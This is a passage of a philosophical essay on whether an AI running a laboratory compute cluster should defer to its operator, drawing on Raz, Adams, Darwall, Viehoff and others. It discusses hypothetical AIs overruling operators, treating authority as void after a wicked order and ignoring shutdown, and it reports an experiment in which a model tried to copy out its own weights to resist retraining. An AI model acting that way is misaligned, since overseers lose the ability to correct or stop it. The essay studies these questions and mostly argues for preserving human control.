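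Following Heuer, Placani adds that if the belief is false, it may explain or excuse what the subject did without justifying it. We excuse ourselves by saying we couldn't have known better, which we wouldn't need to do if the mistaken belief had justified the act. So if the AI has every reason to think the operator is competent but she isn't, it may be blameless for stopping the simulation, even though she had no authority to order it.

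### Checking every order or none

The AI could judge the operator most directly by assessing each order when it arrives and obeying those that seem sensible, but then its own view of the merits would decide what it does, and the order would add nothing. In the earlier example of 100 scheduling decisions, such an AI would disobey the operator in all 23 of their disagreements and be wrong in 19 of them. Adams rejects the same procedure for human subjects. It would make every reason to obey depend on content, require knowledge that subjects often lack, and leave an authority unable to coordinate people who disagree about the merits.

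If the AI never checks its principal, it will obey an incompetent one. It will also obey a captured principal, whose orders serve someone who has bribed, threatened or deceived her. Preemption makes this worse, because the AI has stopped acting on the considerations that would have made it suspicious.

People in institutions rarely do either of these things. *Second-Order Reasons* (1989) argues that many of the second-order reasons people rely on at work don't isolate them from first-order reasons in the way Raz describes, and that relying on these reasons takes some familiarity with the values at stake, often a great deal. A nurse, for example, gives the dose the doctor prescribed without recalculating it, but she knows enough medicine to call him if it is ten times the usual amount. It is hard to say what entitles her to question that dose and not every other one.

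### Track records and credentials

Adams compares subjects with the novices studied by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who asked how people with no expertise can choose between experts. A novice can't judge an expert's work directly, since that would take expertise, so she has to rely on indirect evidence such as degrees, certificates, other experts' opinions and a record of past success. She can judge part of that record because some successes are obvious to anyone, such as a patient recovering or an eclipse coming when an astronomer said it would.

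An AI can use the operator's record without assessing today's order, so its reason to obey stays content-independent. But the record has to be scored against something that doesn't depend on the AI's opinion, such as whether the hardware she called faulty failed when a technician tested it. Suppose the AI instead goes back over those 100 decisions and marks the operator wrong whenever she disagreed with it. It will count 23 errors for her when she made 5, and none for itself. An AI that scores people this way can never discover that someone else's judgment is better than its own, however long the record.

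Such evidence is often missing. When the operator stops a simulation, nobody sees the results it would have produced, whereas if she approves a deletion and a colleague comes looking for the files, everyone learns that she was wrong. An AI that always defers will therefore learn mainly about the orders whose mistakes come to light. The laboratory could finish a random sample of the stopped simulations on a spare machine, but this ties up processors and still won't show whether the results were worth having.

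When outcomes are available, reviewers can learn a good deal about an operator's competence from a modest sample of routine orders. Suppose independent reviewers check 20 orders and report a problem if they find at least 5 mistakes. They have a 4 per cent chance of reporting an operator who errs 10 per cent of the time, and a 76 per cent chance of reporting one who errs 30 per cent of the time. But the orders that matter most are rare. If an operator has ordered three full shutdowns and was right each time, that is weak evidence of competence, because someone who is wrong one time in four would have a 42 per cent chance of the same record.

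Credentials can partly make up for a short record. The laboratory might certify people who have passed an emergency exercise, and the AI could check the certificate without having any view about shutdowns. But neither certificates nor records help much against capture, because an operator who took a bribe this morning still has the certificate and excellent record she had yesterday. To notice the change, the AI needs evidence about her present circumstances, such as a login from an unusual place, or it needs to examine her orders.

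### Clear mistakes

Raz allows subjects to consider a directive's content only far enough to notice clear mistakes. They may disregard a directive that is clearly mistaken, but they may not go over the authority's reasoning to look for a great mistake that isn't clear. For example, a whole-number total of thirty figures is clearly wrong if exactly one of the figures is a fraction.

The cluster AI could follow this rule. If the operator orders it to stop a job that finished yesterday, or gives a job number that belongs to another laboratory, the mistake is clear and probably small. If she orders it to stop the nine-day simulation because she has misread a graph, the mistake is great but not clear, and the AI could find it only by judging for itself whether the simulation should continue. Under Raz's rule, the AI should therefore question the wrong job number but stop the simulation as ordered.

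The rule becomes unstable as the AI improves, because whether a mistake is clear depends on who is checking. A person can easily notice that the total of thirty numbers is missing a fraction, but a computer can redo the whole sum just as easily, so every mistake in it is clear to the computer. If "clear" means "easy to detect", an AI that can review the whole case for a simulation in a second may treat any order it disagrees with as clearly mistaken.

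However, saving effort was only part of the reason for not redoing the authority's work. The cluster AI should not rely on its own assessment of the simulation because it gets such assessments wrong too often, and it would get them wrong just as often if they took no effort. A better rule would therefore count a mistake as clear only if some test other than the AI's own confidence has shown that it detects mistakes of that kind almost without error. Mistakes in job numbers would qualify, but a judgment that a line of research is worthless presumably would not, even if the AI makes it instantly and with complete confidence.

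### Judgment by the designers in advance

The designers could do all of these checks. Before they install the AI, they could compare the operator's decisions with the AI's on cases with known outcomes, list the matters on which she does better, and build the AI to defer to her on those. The AI would then need to recognise only who gave an order and which matter it concerns.

If the facts suffice for authority, this arrangement is complete. If the AI must also believe that the operator is legitimate, it could take the developers' word for it. Kirby quotes Raz as saying that people who can't follow a justification can usually still realise that something is justified, partly by relying on testimony, as everyone does for most of what they believe. The AI would then have to trust the developers as judges of operators. It would still be judging someone's competence, but it would do so once instead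 of thousands of times, and no particular order would depend on that judgment.

A judgment of the operator's competence made in advance goes out of date. The operator may leave, the laboratory may take on work on which nobody tested her, or the AI may improve so much that she makes too many mistakes by comparison to be worth obeying. The developers could put an expiry date on each grant of authority, or have it lapse when outside reviewers find too many mistakes. Someone other than the AI would then judge the content of the operator's instructions from time to time. Between reviews, the AI would go on obeying an operator who had become incompetent, but shorter intervals would limit the damage.

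The developers have more difficulty deciding in advance about orders that no acceptable principal would give. They can't test the operator on those orders, and the AI has to respond somehow when it receives one.

### Wicked orders

If the United States repealed the Thirteenth Amendment and made slavery legal again, the new laws would be void because of their content, and no one would be obliged to support slavery. The political philosopher George Klosko concludes that people can't have a content-independent obligation to obey the law, and that such an obligation would conflict with the idea of limited government. Adams considers this a serious puzzle and rejects the solution of calling the obligation partly content-independent, because a reason that depends on content to any degree is content-dependent.

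Adams replies that a government loses its authority in the act of commanding something as wicked as slavery. A government that sees nothing wrong with slavery has failed to appreciate the clearest moral reasons there are, so nobody should trust it with the subtler ones that ordinary politics involves. On Raz's theory, its authority depended on that judgment. The command fails because its source no longer has authority, and its content matters only indirectly, by showing what the source is like. Adams compares the source to a cup that has held something radioactive, which you have a reason not to drink from even if you fill it with fresh water.

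The reply applies only to egregious injustice. A slightly unjust law still binds, as other mistaken directives do. In Raz's terms, a wicked command is a mistake that is both clear and great. Adams similarly points out that a patient needs no medical training to lose confidence in a doctor whose negligence has killed someone.

Suppose that the operator orders the AI to alter the results of a clinical trial so that a dangerous drug looks safe. The AI should refuse, and Adams's reply explains why if the operator sees nothing wrong with her order. The reply works less well if someone has paid her to give it, because she may know that the order is wicked and still be as good at scheduling as ever. Authority is piecemeal on Raz's account, so her competence at scheduling should leave her authority over scheduling intact. Adams acknowledges that one would have to work out how much of her authority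 the order undermines, and suggests that this depends on trust. That seems right, but being trustworthy is different from knowing best, and the account of her authority would have to include it from the start.

One could instead say that her authority never covered falsifying a trial, just as it never covered the laboratory's payroll. Himma charges that Raz's service conception sets no substantive limits on authority. *The Limits of Razian Authority* defends Raz against this charge and finds that he did describe such limits, though "reluctantly and equivocally". On this approach, the wicked order is void but she keeps the rest of her authority. Klosko could fairly object that a list of forbidden acts makes an order's authority depend partly on its content, but so does any limit on an authority's scope.

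### After one wicked order

The two replies to Klosko lead to different behaviour after the operator's order to falsify the trial. On the view that the order exceeded her authority, the AI refuses it but keeps obeying her other orders. On Adams's view, her later orders don't bind either, so if she next tells the AI to shut down, it has no more reason to obey her than to obey a visitor. Adams allows that the mistake might be a temporary lapse and that the operator might regain her authority, though not immediately, and the worse the order, the less likely it was a lapse.

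An AI that reasoned this way would be dangerous, because it might be wrong about the first order. Perhaps the operator wanted a falsified copy of the trial to test the laboratory's fraud detection and forgot to say so. Suppose the AI receives 10,000 innocent orders a year and mistakes 1 in 10,000 for an egregious one. If it refuses only the orders it misjudges, the laboratory loses about one order a year. If it stops deferring altogether after its first mistake, there is a 63 per cent chance that it will do so within a year, and it will then ignore the people who could correct the mistake.

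An intruder who can send one message in the operator's name could deliberately undermine her authority by ordering an atrocity. The AI would refuse, conclude that she had no authority, and ignore her when she tried to shut it down. An AI whose goals conflict with hers would also have a motive to interpret her orders as monstrous.

Adams notes that a lapse in a large institution may be the work of a rogue official, which suggests a safer rule. The AI could treat the order as evidence against this operator, report it to the laboratory, and take further instructions from the director. If the director repeated the order after learning what it involved, that would be evidence against the laboratory too, and the AI would need someone outside the laboratory to turn to.

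The AI can also consider how much harm it would do by wrongly obeying an order. If a corrupt operator orders a shutdown, the laboratory usually loses some computing time, but if she orders the AI to falsify a trial, patients may die. So it makes sense to require very little of someone who orders the AI to stop and much more of someone who orders it to do something drastic, at least where stopping is safe. It would not be safe to stop a system that runs a power grid, for example.

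Raz's theory supports only part of this policy. A subject without an authority acts on its own judgment, so the AI would be free to do the same once the laboratory had lost its authority. Developers would instead want it to refuse the wicked order and then do as little as possible. Raz's theory can support that restraint while it is doubtful whether the order was wicked, because an AI that has just found its operator monstrous has some reason to suspect that it has misunderstood her. If the AI knows that the order was wicked, this argument no longer applies.

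### When the AI can tell which disagreements are sound

The case for deferring in all 23 disagreements assumed that the AI could not tell the 4 it got right from the 19 it got wrong. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli 2026) examines the same assumption as it applies to belief. In the paper's example, an agent finds a security flaw in a program by sound reasoning. A very reliable evaluator then warns it, without pointing to any error, that investigations like this one usually go wrong. The warning is mistaken in this case. It is higher-order evidence, meaning it bears on whether the agent reasoned well and only indirectly on whether the flaw exists.

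The usual defence of giving up the belief is that an agent who can't tell when such warnings are misleading does best to heed them all. Agolli traces this defence to the philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, who argues that people can't normally do better, because they would have to be sensitive to errors they had failed to notice. The defence assumes that the agent can't do better by trying to tell accurate warnings from misleading ones than by heeding them all, a premise Agolli calls No Discrimination.

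In Agolli's example, an agent receives 1,000 warnings, of which 900 are accurate. It gains a point for keeping a well-founded conclusion and loses one for keeping an ill-founded conclusion. If it gives up every conclusion, it scores 0, and if it keeps them all, it scores −800. Suppose an internal signal is present in 95 per cent of the well-founded cases and 5 per cent of the others. An agent that keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present keeps 95 well-founded conclusions and 45 ill-founded ones. It scores 50, so deferring is no longer the best policy.

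The same calculation applies to the operator's orders. If the AI disobeys only when it has such a signal, it gains a correct decision each time the signal appears in one of the 4 disagreements where the AI is right, and loses one each time it appears in one of the 19 where the AI is wrong. If the signal appears in 3 of the 4 and 1 of the 19, the laboratory gets 97 decisions right instead of 95. If it appears in 3 of the 4 and 5 of the 19, the laboratory gets only 93 right. The second signal is informative, since it is nearly three times as common when the AI is right, but it would have to be more than 4.75 times (19/4) as common to be worth acting on.

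General accuracy is a poor guide to whether a signal meets this standard. In a fuller version of Agolli's example, the part of the agent that assesses its own conclusions is right in 920 of 1,000 cases. But it rejects a conclusion the agent would otherwise keep in 101 of the 1,000, and it is wrong in 57 of those rejections. Similarly, the cluster AI is right in 80 per cent of all its decisions but in only 17 per cent of its disagreements with the operator. A developer who wants to know whether the AI should ever overrule her has to measure its accuracy when they disagree.

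If the AI passes that measurement, the operator's authority doesn't cover the cases that the signal picks out, so the AI shouldn't always defer. But its confidence that it has such a signal isn't enough to justify an exception. The evidence has to come from checking its past disagreements with the operator against the facts.

There is some evidence that language models contain information of this kind. Agolli cites Orgad and colleagues (2025), who trained classifiers on a model's internal states to detect its errors. On one set of questions, the classifier scored 0.85, where 0.5 is chance, and the model scored 0.74 when asked whether its answer was true. Agolli stresses that such results concern whether answers are correct, not whether the reasoning behind them was sound, and that nobody has shown that a current system meets all the argument's conditions. Other research Agolli cites gives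 reason for caution about self-review, since models told to check their answers without outside feedback changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

Even an AI with a good signal has alternatives to disobeying. Agolli holds that a warning can have more authority over what an agent does than over what it believes, so an agent may reasonably keep its conclusion and still postpone an irreversible step. The cluster AI could keep believing that the simulation is sound, tell the operator that this is one of the disagreements in which it is usually right, and stop the job if she repeats the order. She would then benefit from the signal and keep the final decision. This also guards against a signal that works on some matters and fails on others. The classifiers that Orgad and colleagues trained on one set of questions did poorly on another, and a signal that had been reliable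 for thousands of scheduling decisions might be worthless for an order to shut down.

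## Grounds of authority other than competence

A referee can send off a player who had a better view of the foul than he did. The decision binds the player because the referee made it, and a spectator with better eyesight can't send anyone off. If the operator's authority over the cluster is like the referee's, the AI needs to find out whether she is the operator, not whether she schedules jobs better than it does. Anyone who takes this view rejects the second premise of the argument against neutrality, that a principal has authority only if the AI conforms better to its baseline reasons by following her.

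Raz's account can also explain a referee's authority, since players who want a game do better by accepting one person's rulings than by arguing over every foul. But it explains only why someone should referee, and leaves open why it should be this person rather than a spectator.

### A practice of recognition

In his 1982 essay, Hart traced a commander's authority to a practice in which the people around her generally treat her words as peremptory, content-independent reasons. On the cluster, the night staff stop what they are doing when the duty operator tells them to, without asking whether she is the best scheduler. Hart thought people could take part in such a practice out of self-interest or habit, or because everyone else does, without morally approving of it.

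Raz objected that an appeal to practice can't distinguish a rule from a reason that many people happen to share. Everyone in the laboratory may carry an umbrella in the rain and think it foolish not to, though no rule requires umbrellas. A more serious problem is that people can treat something as a reason when it isn't one, as gang members do when they treat their leader's word as final. Hart can fairly reply that he was describing what it is to hold authority within a group, and not whether a particular member ought to obey, but this leaves the AI's own reason to defer unexplained. The appeal to practice would also let developers manufacture authority, because if most of the operator's subjects were AIs trained to follow her, their trained deference would be the practice.

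Hart's account requires facts about whose word the staff recognise as authoritative and on which subjects, and an observer can learn a lot about this by watching them. But a practice may not settle cases that have never come up. If the duty operator has never been off sick, there may be no fact about whose word counts when she is.

### The standing to make demands

Darwall thinks authority requires the standing to demand something of people and to hold them accountable if they don't do it. If you are standing on someone's foot, he can demand that you move because it is his foot. A bystander can demand it too, as a member of the moral community, though with a different kind of standing. Neither needs to know more than you do. Star and Delmas (2011) explain in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority* that, for Darwall, authority, valid demands, accountability and the special reasons that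 demands give can only be understood together, and no fact that leaves all of them out can establish that someone has authority.

Darwall's best-known counterexample to Raz involves a financial expert. Suppose a man would provide better for his retirement if he simply did what she told him, and he has no sufficient reason not to. Raz's normal justification thesis seems to imply that she has authority over him. Darwall thinks she plainly has none, because the man has no obligation to obey her, however foolish it would be to ignore her.

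Raz agrees that the financial expert lacks practical authority but denies that his thesis implies she has it. McBride (2011), *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, reads him as arguing that when she tells the man which fund to choose, he should believe her because she is an expert. He then knows what to do as well as she does, so he gains nothing by treating her words as an order. McBride adds that Raz makes an exception for instructions that coordinate people or set a definite boundary where there was none.

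This answer requires Raz to concede a good deal. In the earlier example, the operator was right in 19 of her 23 disagreements with the AI. If her record persuades the AI that the job should stop, Raz's answer seems to turn her order into expert testimony, which a well-informed AI may discount. Perhaps she keeps her authority when the AI has read the logs and still can't believe her. Her authority is more secure where her decision itself helps determine what should be done. Suppose two projects have equal claims on tonight's processors and both teams will plan around her choice. Until she chooses, there is no fact about which project should run first, so she can't know it better than the AI does. Her choice settles the question, and orders in similar cases can also supply an answer that didn't exist before.

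Star and Delmas defend Raz differently, by questioning Darwall's intuition. If you hire a life coach who orders you out of bed at seven, they think the order binds you, even if staying in bed would be imprudent but not immoral. They suggest we hesitate to say so only because we rarely know what is best for other adults. They also consider a stranger who has secretly collected accurate information about you and turns up with a life-changing instruction. Darwall could say that the stranger lacks authority because, unlike the coach, he has no contract with you. Star and Delmas reply that Raz can also explain the difference, because you have good grounds to trust the coach and none to trust the stranger.

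Trust doesn't explain every such case. A consultant might study the cluster from outside for a year, then send the AI orders along with proof that his decisions would have been better than the operator's throughout. The AI would then have grounds to trust his judgment about scheduling, but it would still be odd if it had to obey him, since nobody had put him in charge.

Darwall's account has a different difficulty with AI, because a demand in his sense presupposes that whoever receives it is free and rational and can answer for ignoring it. If the AI can't be accountable, the operator can't have this kind of authority over it, even if she was clearly appointed. So the account depends on there being a definite fact about what sort of agent the AI is. Raz also thinks that Darwall explains only who may demand that people fulfill the duties they already have, whereas Raz wants to explain how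 governments and parents can give people new duties.

The last part of their paper, which Star wrote, proposes a minimal conception of authority. On this view, the problem of authority is how anyone can be justifiably subject to directives from outside himself, and any external fact that gives him a reason can be such a directive. Another person's pain, for example, directs you to help her. Even an alarm clock might have authority over someone who does better by getting up when it rings. One advantage of this conception is that it can be applied to an AI without deciding whether the AI has a will that it can subject to someone else's. But it also puts an operator's order in the same class as a temperature sensor's reading. Both have authority only through some connection with the AI's other reasons, so the conception doesn't explain why the operator's holding the job should matter by itself.

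### Accepting responsibility

Suppose you are hiking with a friend who is a doctor, far from any phone signal, and you find badly injured hikers. Adams, in *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority*, argues that your friend has authority over you because four conditions hold. You have a duty to help the hikers, and you are more likely to fulfil it by following her than by relying on your own judgment. She also accepts the responsibility of giving orders, and she is trustworthy enough for the power she will have over you. If she cared more about studying hiking injuries than treating them, she would fail the last condition, and you should at most treat her instructions as information.

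The second condition is roughly Raz's normal justification thesis, so Adams keeps competence as a requirement. But he thinks Raz makes authority too easy to acquire, and mentions the worry that we would be subject to the authority of cooking instructors and reliable computers. On Adams's account, an AI that outperforms the operator still has no authority over her if it can't understand and accept responsibility for what she does on its orders, because it then fails the third condition.

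One might object that accepting responsibility makes someone a good commander but isn't necessary for authority, since bad commanders have authority too. Adams replies that parents' powers over their children likewise depend on accepting a duty of care, and that parents who abuse a child lose those powers. The comparison is persuasive where whoever is under the authority has something to lose. Adams derives his conditions partly from people's right to run their own lives and from how vulnerable they become when they defer, and an AI may have no such right and no interests of its own. But patients whose records are on the cluster are vulnerable to the operator's orders, which is reason enough to require her to be trustworthy, whether or not the AI has rights or interests.

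Institutions complicate this, because a night operator may be an unremarkable person whose character nobody has examined. Adams says that an official's authority is delegated from the institution, and that the institution as a whole must be trustworthy, including its rules against abuse of office. The AI could then follow the operator because of the laboratory that appointed her. This would require determinate facts about the AI's duty, whether the laboratory's directives help the AI fulfil it, and the operator's appointment.

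Owens, in *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, argues that a binding command transfers responsibility. If an officer orders a soldier to confiscate a car, the officer answers for the confiscation, whereas someone who asks a friend for a favour shares responsibility with the friend who does it. The soldier is still responsible for identifying the officer correctly, listening carefully to the order, checking that it doesn't exceed the officer's remit and refusing to commit an atrocity. He can do all this without deciding whether the officer is a better judge than he is of which cars the army needs.

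### Consent and contract

Most people would say that an employer may give orders because the employee agreed to take the job. Raz gives consent only a secondary role. Adams attributes this to Raz's focus on whether it is rational to defer. You should consent only if there are already good reasons to defer, and then the consent adds little. Adams objects that consent can create a new duty and so change who has the right to decide. An employee who has agreed to follow instructions presumably fulfils that duty better by following them than by second-guessing them, even if her manager is no wiser than she is. But her agreement could not bind her to commit murder, because nobody can waive other people's right to live.

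An AI hasn't agreed to take a job. Developers could train it to say that it agrees, but its agreement would only reflect their choice. Owens (2026), in *Authority and Agreement*, remarks that people would normally regard forced labour as illicit even if it brought the same benefits as employment. Perhaps human consent matters instead. The laboratory's members have agreed on who runs the cluster, and the AI may have reason to respect their arrangement, as a visitor would. That reason would then depend on what they agreed and whether the agreement is still in force.

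Owens distinguishes an owner's authority from an employer's, which suggests that ownership doesn't always make consent unnecessary. You can tell a guest to leave your house or keep out of a certain room, but you can't direct him as if he were a servant. To do that, you need a contract of employment or, at the extreme, a claim to own the person. So the laboratory's ownership of the cluster could support an order to stop using it, which covers shutdown, but not an order to write a report or do most of the other things people want from AI systems. If the AI is only a piece of equipment, the laboratory may use it for anything lawful, but using equipment isn't exercising authority over it.

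In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) proposes a real bargain, a social contract from which both humans and AIs gain. It would replace the threats in current safety training, which Sekatskaya regards as coercion because it makes an AI comply under threat of modification or destruction. Such threats work only if the AI values its own survival and its designers keep a permanent advantage over it, and Sekatskaya thinks they can't keep that advantage. The threats also give the AI an incentive to hide what it wants.

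In a 2024 experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues gave Claude 3 Opus training objectives that conflicted with its values. Sekatskaya reports that in one setting the model tried to copy out its own weights 35 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent when it had no information about a new objective. The experiment tested one model in a situation designed to produce conflict, so it shows that a motive to resist can arise, but not that coercion generally produces one.

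A contract would also require an AI to have more definite goals than deference does. Two parties can bargain only if there is some fact about what each would gain, and an AI with indeterminate goals may have nothing in particular to bargain for. Sekatskaya expects genuine agency only from future models with stable personalities. But even those models might not agree to obey. Owens observes that once a journey has begun, a passenger can give new instructions about how to do the job to his own chauffeur but not to a cab driver. An AI that was free to negotiate might prefer terms like the cab driver's, under which people couldn't give it new instructions about how to do a task once it had started.

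### Voting

Suppose the cluster's 40 users vote 23 to 17 to let long jobs interrupt short ones. Raz's test did not settle whether the operator has authority over such design choices, because the result depended on the AI's goal, but the vote settles it whatever that goal is.

Raz holds that democracy's legitimacy depends on its "ability to deliver sound decisions" (quoted in Rondel 2012, *Raz on Authority and Democracy*). Rondel replies that there is no way to verify that democracies decide better than every alternative, and that the claim is in any case false. Estlund pointed out that voters who share a prejudice can do worse than a coin toss. Rondel concludes that some of a democratic decision's authority must come from the procedure, which includes everyone and counts each person equally.

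The AI had no vote, so it isn't obvious why fairness to the users should give it a reason to defer. The best answer seems to be that the users share the cluster as equals, and an AI that overrode them would give its own judgment more weight than all of theirs. Raz could object that a fair procedure that regularly led to disaster wouldn't bind anyone. That seems right, and Rondel can accept it, because he claims only that results aren't the whole explanation. The users then have to vote reasonably well, but they don't have to know better than the AI. There must also be facts about who was entitled to vote, what the question was and how many voted each way.

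Few AI developers are run as democracies. Some philosophers regard companies as private governments and conclude that employees should have a vote. *Legitimate Authority and the Business Corporation* (Beckman, 2026) disputes the premise that companies necessarily govern by authority. Even if a developer's employees did vote, that would give no say to the many other people its AI affects.

### The value of control

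A woman paralysed by ALS may need an aide to act for her. If she tells him which book to fetch, it doesn't matter that he would have chosen a better one, because she needs control over her surroundings. Viehoff's draft paper *Authority and Control* (2025) uses a similar case to argue that authority is normally justified by the value of one person's controlling another's actions by say-so. The person being directed must also have an undefeated reason to help realise that value.

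Control by say-so takes few resources, because the person giving orders needn't monitor, bribe or threaten anyone. It is also precise. A head chef can change one dish to suit the rest of the menu just by telling a cook to poach the fish. Owens reports a similar argument by the economist Ronald Coase about why firms exist. If every worker were an independent contractor, the parties would have to renegotiate whenever a machine broke down or someone called in sick, whereas a manager can just reassign people.

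For Viehoff, a directive controls what someone does only if he would follow it in a range of circumstances, including some in which he would much rather not. He doesn't have to be acting out of obedience every time. If the cluster AI was about to stop the simulation anyway, it is still under the operator's control as long as her order would have stopped it otherwise. This suits developers, who care more about whether an AI would stop than about why it did. The account also explains why the financial expert lacks authority over the investor, who isn't rationally required to maximise his returns and may prefer to avoid unethical companies or to own a piece of his favourite football club.

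This is probably the most promising account of why an AI should accept shutdown. As long as people can't verify an AI's goals, they have good reason to want a reliable way to stop it, even if it would usually make the better decision. The operator's competence still matters, because control by a reckless person may be useless or even harmful. But she only has to be competent enough for her control to be worth having, even if the AI is more competent.

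However, control could be valuable to people without the AI having a reason to provide it. You might benefit from controlling your neighbour's car, but he still has no reason to let you. Viehoff therefore requires that the subject have a reason to help, which raises the question of the AI's baseline reasons again. If those come only from its own indeterminate goals, there may be no fact about whether it has a reason to help. Raz could also include the account in his own by counting any reason to leave people in control among the baseline reasons.

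### Oversight without general obedience

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, bases the company's authority on its role rather than its competence. When a model's principals diverge on safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes get the final say by default. Anthropic grounds this priority in current laws and norms, which make it responsible for the model's training and oversight, and not in any special wisdom or virtue of its own. It adds that a model that chose a different overseer, or none, would be dangerous for that reason alone.

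The first part of this resembles Hart's account, since it appeals to what a society actually recognises, and the remark about choosing an overseer is closer to an argument from control. Neither part requires Anthropic to know better than the model. But laws and norms could at most determine who oversees the model, and don't by themselves give it a reason to accept that oversight. That reason has to come mainly from the argument from control.

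The priority requires less than full obedience. Anthropic lets the model disagree, object through legitimate channels and refuse tasks it finds sufficiently unethical, even when Anthropic asks for them. But the model may not deceive or sabotage its overseers, copy itself elsewhere, or resist shutdown or retraining. If someone steals its weights, or Anthropic engages in extreme misconduct through its official processes, the model is supposed to stop helping and become passive, but still not resist shutdown. OpenAI's chain of command, by comparison, also ranks the everyday instructions of developers and users.

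A good argument for this restriction is that an AI that obeys whoever holds an office is only as safe as that person. Someone who wants to carry out a crime through a human institution usually needs many people to cooperate, and any of them may refuse. If obedient AIs did their work, he would need nobody else. Making obedience a safety aim would also remove part of what makes the transfer of responsibility tolerable, since on Owens's account the soldier is still responsible for refusing an atrocity. These are reasons against an AI that does whatever it is told, but they don't show that it should resist being told to stop. An AI that refuses to help with a crime and then lets people switch it off has not helped the criminal, except in the unusual case where stopping is itself the harm.

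### Three disputed orders

Suppose an intruder signs in with the operator's password and orders the AI to delete the climate archive. Nobody appointed him, agreed to his orders or voted for him, and the laboratory gains nothing from his control. He also fails the test in Himma (2026), *Practical Authority as Grounded in a Plausible Claim of Right*, because he has no more claim of right than a robber does. Competence alone is a less reliable test, because the intruder may be an excellent scheduler. Hart's theory gives an unclear answer if the staff have always followed whatever came from the operator's account, since their practice may never have distinguished the operator from her password.

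An AI may not know who sent an order, but the order's content can be evidence of its source. Suppose intruders send 1 in 10,000 of the messages from the account of a person with authority over the AI. She orders a mass deletion in 1 message out of 5,000, and intruders do so in half of theirs. About one mass deletion order in five then comes from an intruder. If she orders a job stopped in 1 message out of 20, and intruders do so in 1 out of 10, only about 1 stop order in 5,000 is forged. So it makes sense for the AI to stop a job immediately but telephone her before deleting an archive. It can use the content this way without judging whether the deletion is a good idea.

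Suppose the laboratory's board splits after a tied election, and two groups with genuine credentials each claim to be the board. One orders the AI to finish the simulation, and the other orders it to shut the cluster down. The charter has no rule for ties, the staff are divided, and their contracts require them only to obey "the board". Both groups may well have a plausible claim of right, and there may be no fact about which one is the board. The value of having somebody in control is no reason to prefer either group.

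The unanimity reply works here as it did for indeterminate goals. If both groups order the AI to protect the trial data, that order binds it whichever of them is the board. When they disagree, the AI can save the simulation's state and delete nothing, so that either group can still get what it wants later, and it can avoid resisting if one of them switches the cluster off. If a court then rules in favour of one group, that group becomes the board, even if there was no earlier fact about who the board was for an investigation to find. Authority based on competence can't be settled this way, because a court can't make an operator good at scheduling by ruling that she is.

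Suppose instead that the director, whose appointment nobody disputes, orders the AI to falsify the clinical trial. On most of the accounts, holding the office isn't enough to authorise this. Adams holds that someone who commands murder fails the conditions of responsibility and trustworthiness, and the same presumably applies to an order that would kill patients. Employees can't consent on the patients' behalf, and the harm to them outweighs any value in the director's control. On Darwall's account, even a visitor with no authority over the cluster has standing to demand that nobody harm the patients. Hart's account contains no such limit unless the staff's practice does, but he thought a rule could be valid law and still be too wicked to obey.

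To apply these limits, the AI has to make a moral judgment about the content of the order, and there has to be a fact that makes that judgment right or wrong. But the AI doesn't have to compare its competence with the director's, and it needs to make such judgments only in extreme cases, where people with very different moral views usually agree.

### What records can settle

On these accounts, the AI mostly has to establish who holds the office, whether that person sent the order and whether the office covers the matter. Much of this is recorded in the laboratory's appointment letters, rotas and job descriptions, which other people wrote before the dispute began. An outsider can check these records without having any view about scheduling. Competence is harder to check because nobody sees what a stopped simulation would have produced.

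Records are weaker evidence about who sent a particular order, because an intruder with the director's password leaves the same log entry as she does. Anyone who can edit the records can also abuse them. A director could keep herself on the list of directors after being dismissed, and the AI could choose its own principal. The laboratory should therefore keep a copy with someone outside, such as its university or a regulator.

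Competence still matters to the laboratory, since a clear rota may list someone who can't do the job. But it is up to the people who make appointments to deal with that, and the AI can treat the person listed as the operator until they dismiss her.

Jurisdiction causes more trouble than appointment because job descriptions are usually vague. A contract that says the operator "manages the cluster" may not settle whether she can order the AI to submit to retraining. The AI has read every document, and there may be nothing more to find. The laboratory can settle this by specifying in writing who may order retraining, preferably before anyone gives the order.
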